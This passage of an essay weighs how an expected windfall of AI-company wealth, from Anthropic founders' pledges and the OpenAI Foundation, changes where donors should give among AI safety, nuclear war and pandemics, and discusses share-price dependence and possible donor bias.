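The opposite conclusion is that other donors should leave AI to the people who made their fortunes in it. In the philanthropy-only version of the break-even test, the next dollar currently does more good on AI than on nuclear war, and more still on pandemics. If AI giving rose to $6.84 billion a year while nuclear giving stayed at $45 million and pandemic giving at $150 million, the next dollar would do 1.5 times as much good on nuclear war as on AI, and about 15 times as much on pandemics.

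It probably won't stay there, because part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to pandemic work. None of the foundation's three main programmes is about nuclear war. The argument for giving to causes other than AI because AI money is coming is therefore more secure for nuclear war than for pandemics, although it requires a larger windfall to hold for nuclear war.

Money also doesn't use up funding opportunities until it is spent. If AI safety groups can spend only a small part of the $6.84 billion, or if dangerous systems arrive before donors have sold their shares, AI safety will be less crowded than forecast. A donor who expects such systems by 2028 should give the windfall little weight in either direction.

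Both conclusions count against saving money now to give to AI safety in 2030, when $20 billion could already be waiting to be spent. They also give a small donor little reason to fund ordinary research that can wait. The donor's remaining choice is between AI work that has to happen early and work on a different risk.

If, as forecast, money is about to become much more plentiful than skilled people, a job-seeker who starts learning to run projects or assess grants in 2026 will have some experience when the money arrives. Skills that would also be useful in biosecurity or government are still a sensible precaution.

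### Dependence on the AI companies

The value of the founders' pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and fell as low as $75.61 five days later (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On paper, that cut the pledges from about $150 billion to $102 billion, a loss roughly sixteen times everything philanthropists have given to AI safety so far. By 4 December the price had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

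TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut safety funding just when it was most needed, but that depends on why the shares fall. The danger may have shrunk along with the money if investors lose faith because AI has stopped improving, but it could be greater than ever if Anthropic's shares collapse because a less careful competitor has overtaken it. A field that relies on two companies' shares has no protection against the second case, so donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere have some reason to keep funding safety work.

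Donors may also favour the companies that made them rich. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported concerns about the foundation's independence from OpenAI. On Ransohoff's figures, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $2.2 billion, more than all philanthropists together are giving to AI safety this year. Its staff may still fund honest critics, but the critics' work could reduce the foundation's endowment.

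Some funders have tried to stay independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. When Coefficient invests in AI businesses, it donates its shares by default to a malaria charity, so that it gains nothing from policies that help those businesses. Berger, whose foundation may advise many of the new donors, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

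Any bias among the new donors will probably show in what they don't fund, such as campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. A small donor who thinks such campaigns would reduce the risk could still find them short of money in 2028, even if the rest of the field receives billions.
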